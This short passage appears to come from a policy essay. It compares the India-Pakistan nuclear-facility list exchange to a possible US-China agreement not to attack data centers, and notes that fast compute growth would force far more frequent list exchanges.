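India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. Each country gives its rival part of the information needed for a target list, in return for a promise not to attack the sites. The United States and China could try something similar for data centers, but if compute keeps growing at its present rate, a yearly list would cover only about 30 percent of capacity by the time the next one was due. They would have to exchange lists far more often, and decide whether the promise still held if one of them suspected the other of training a forbidden model.
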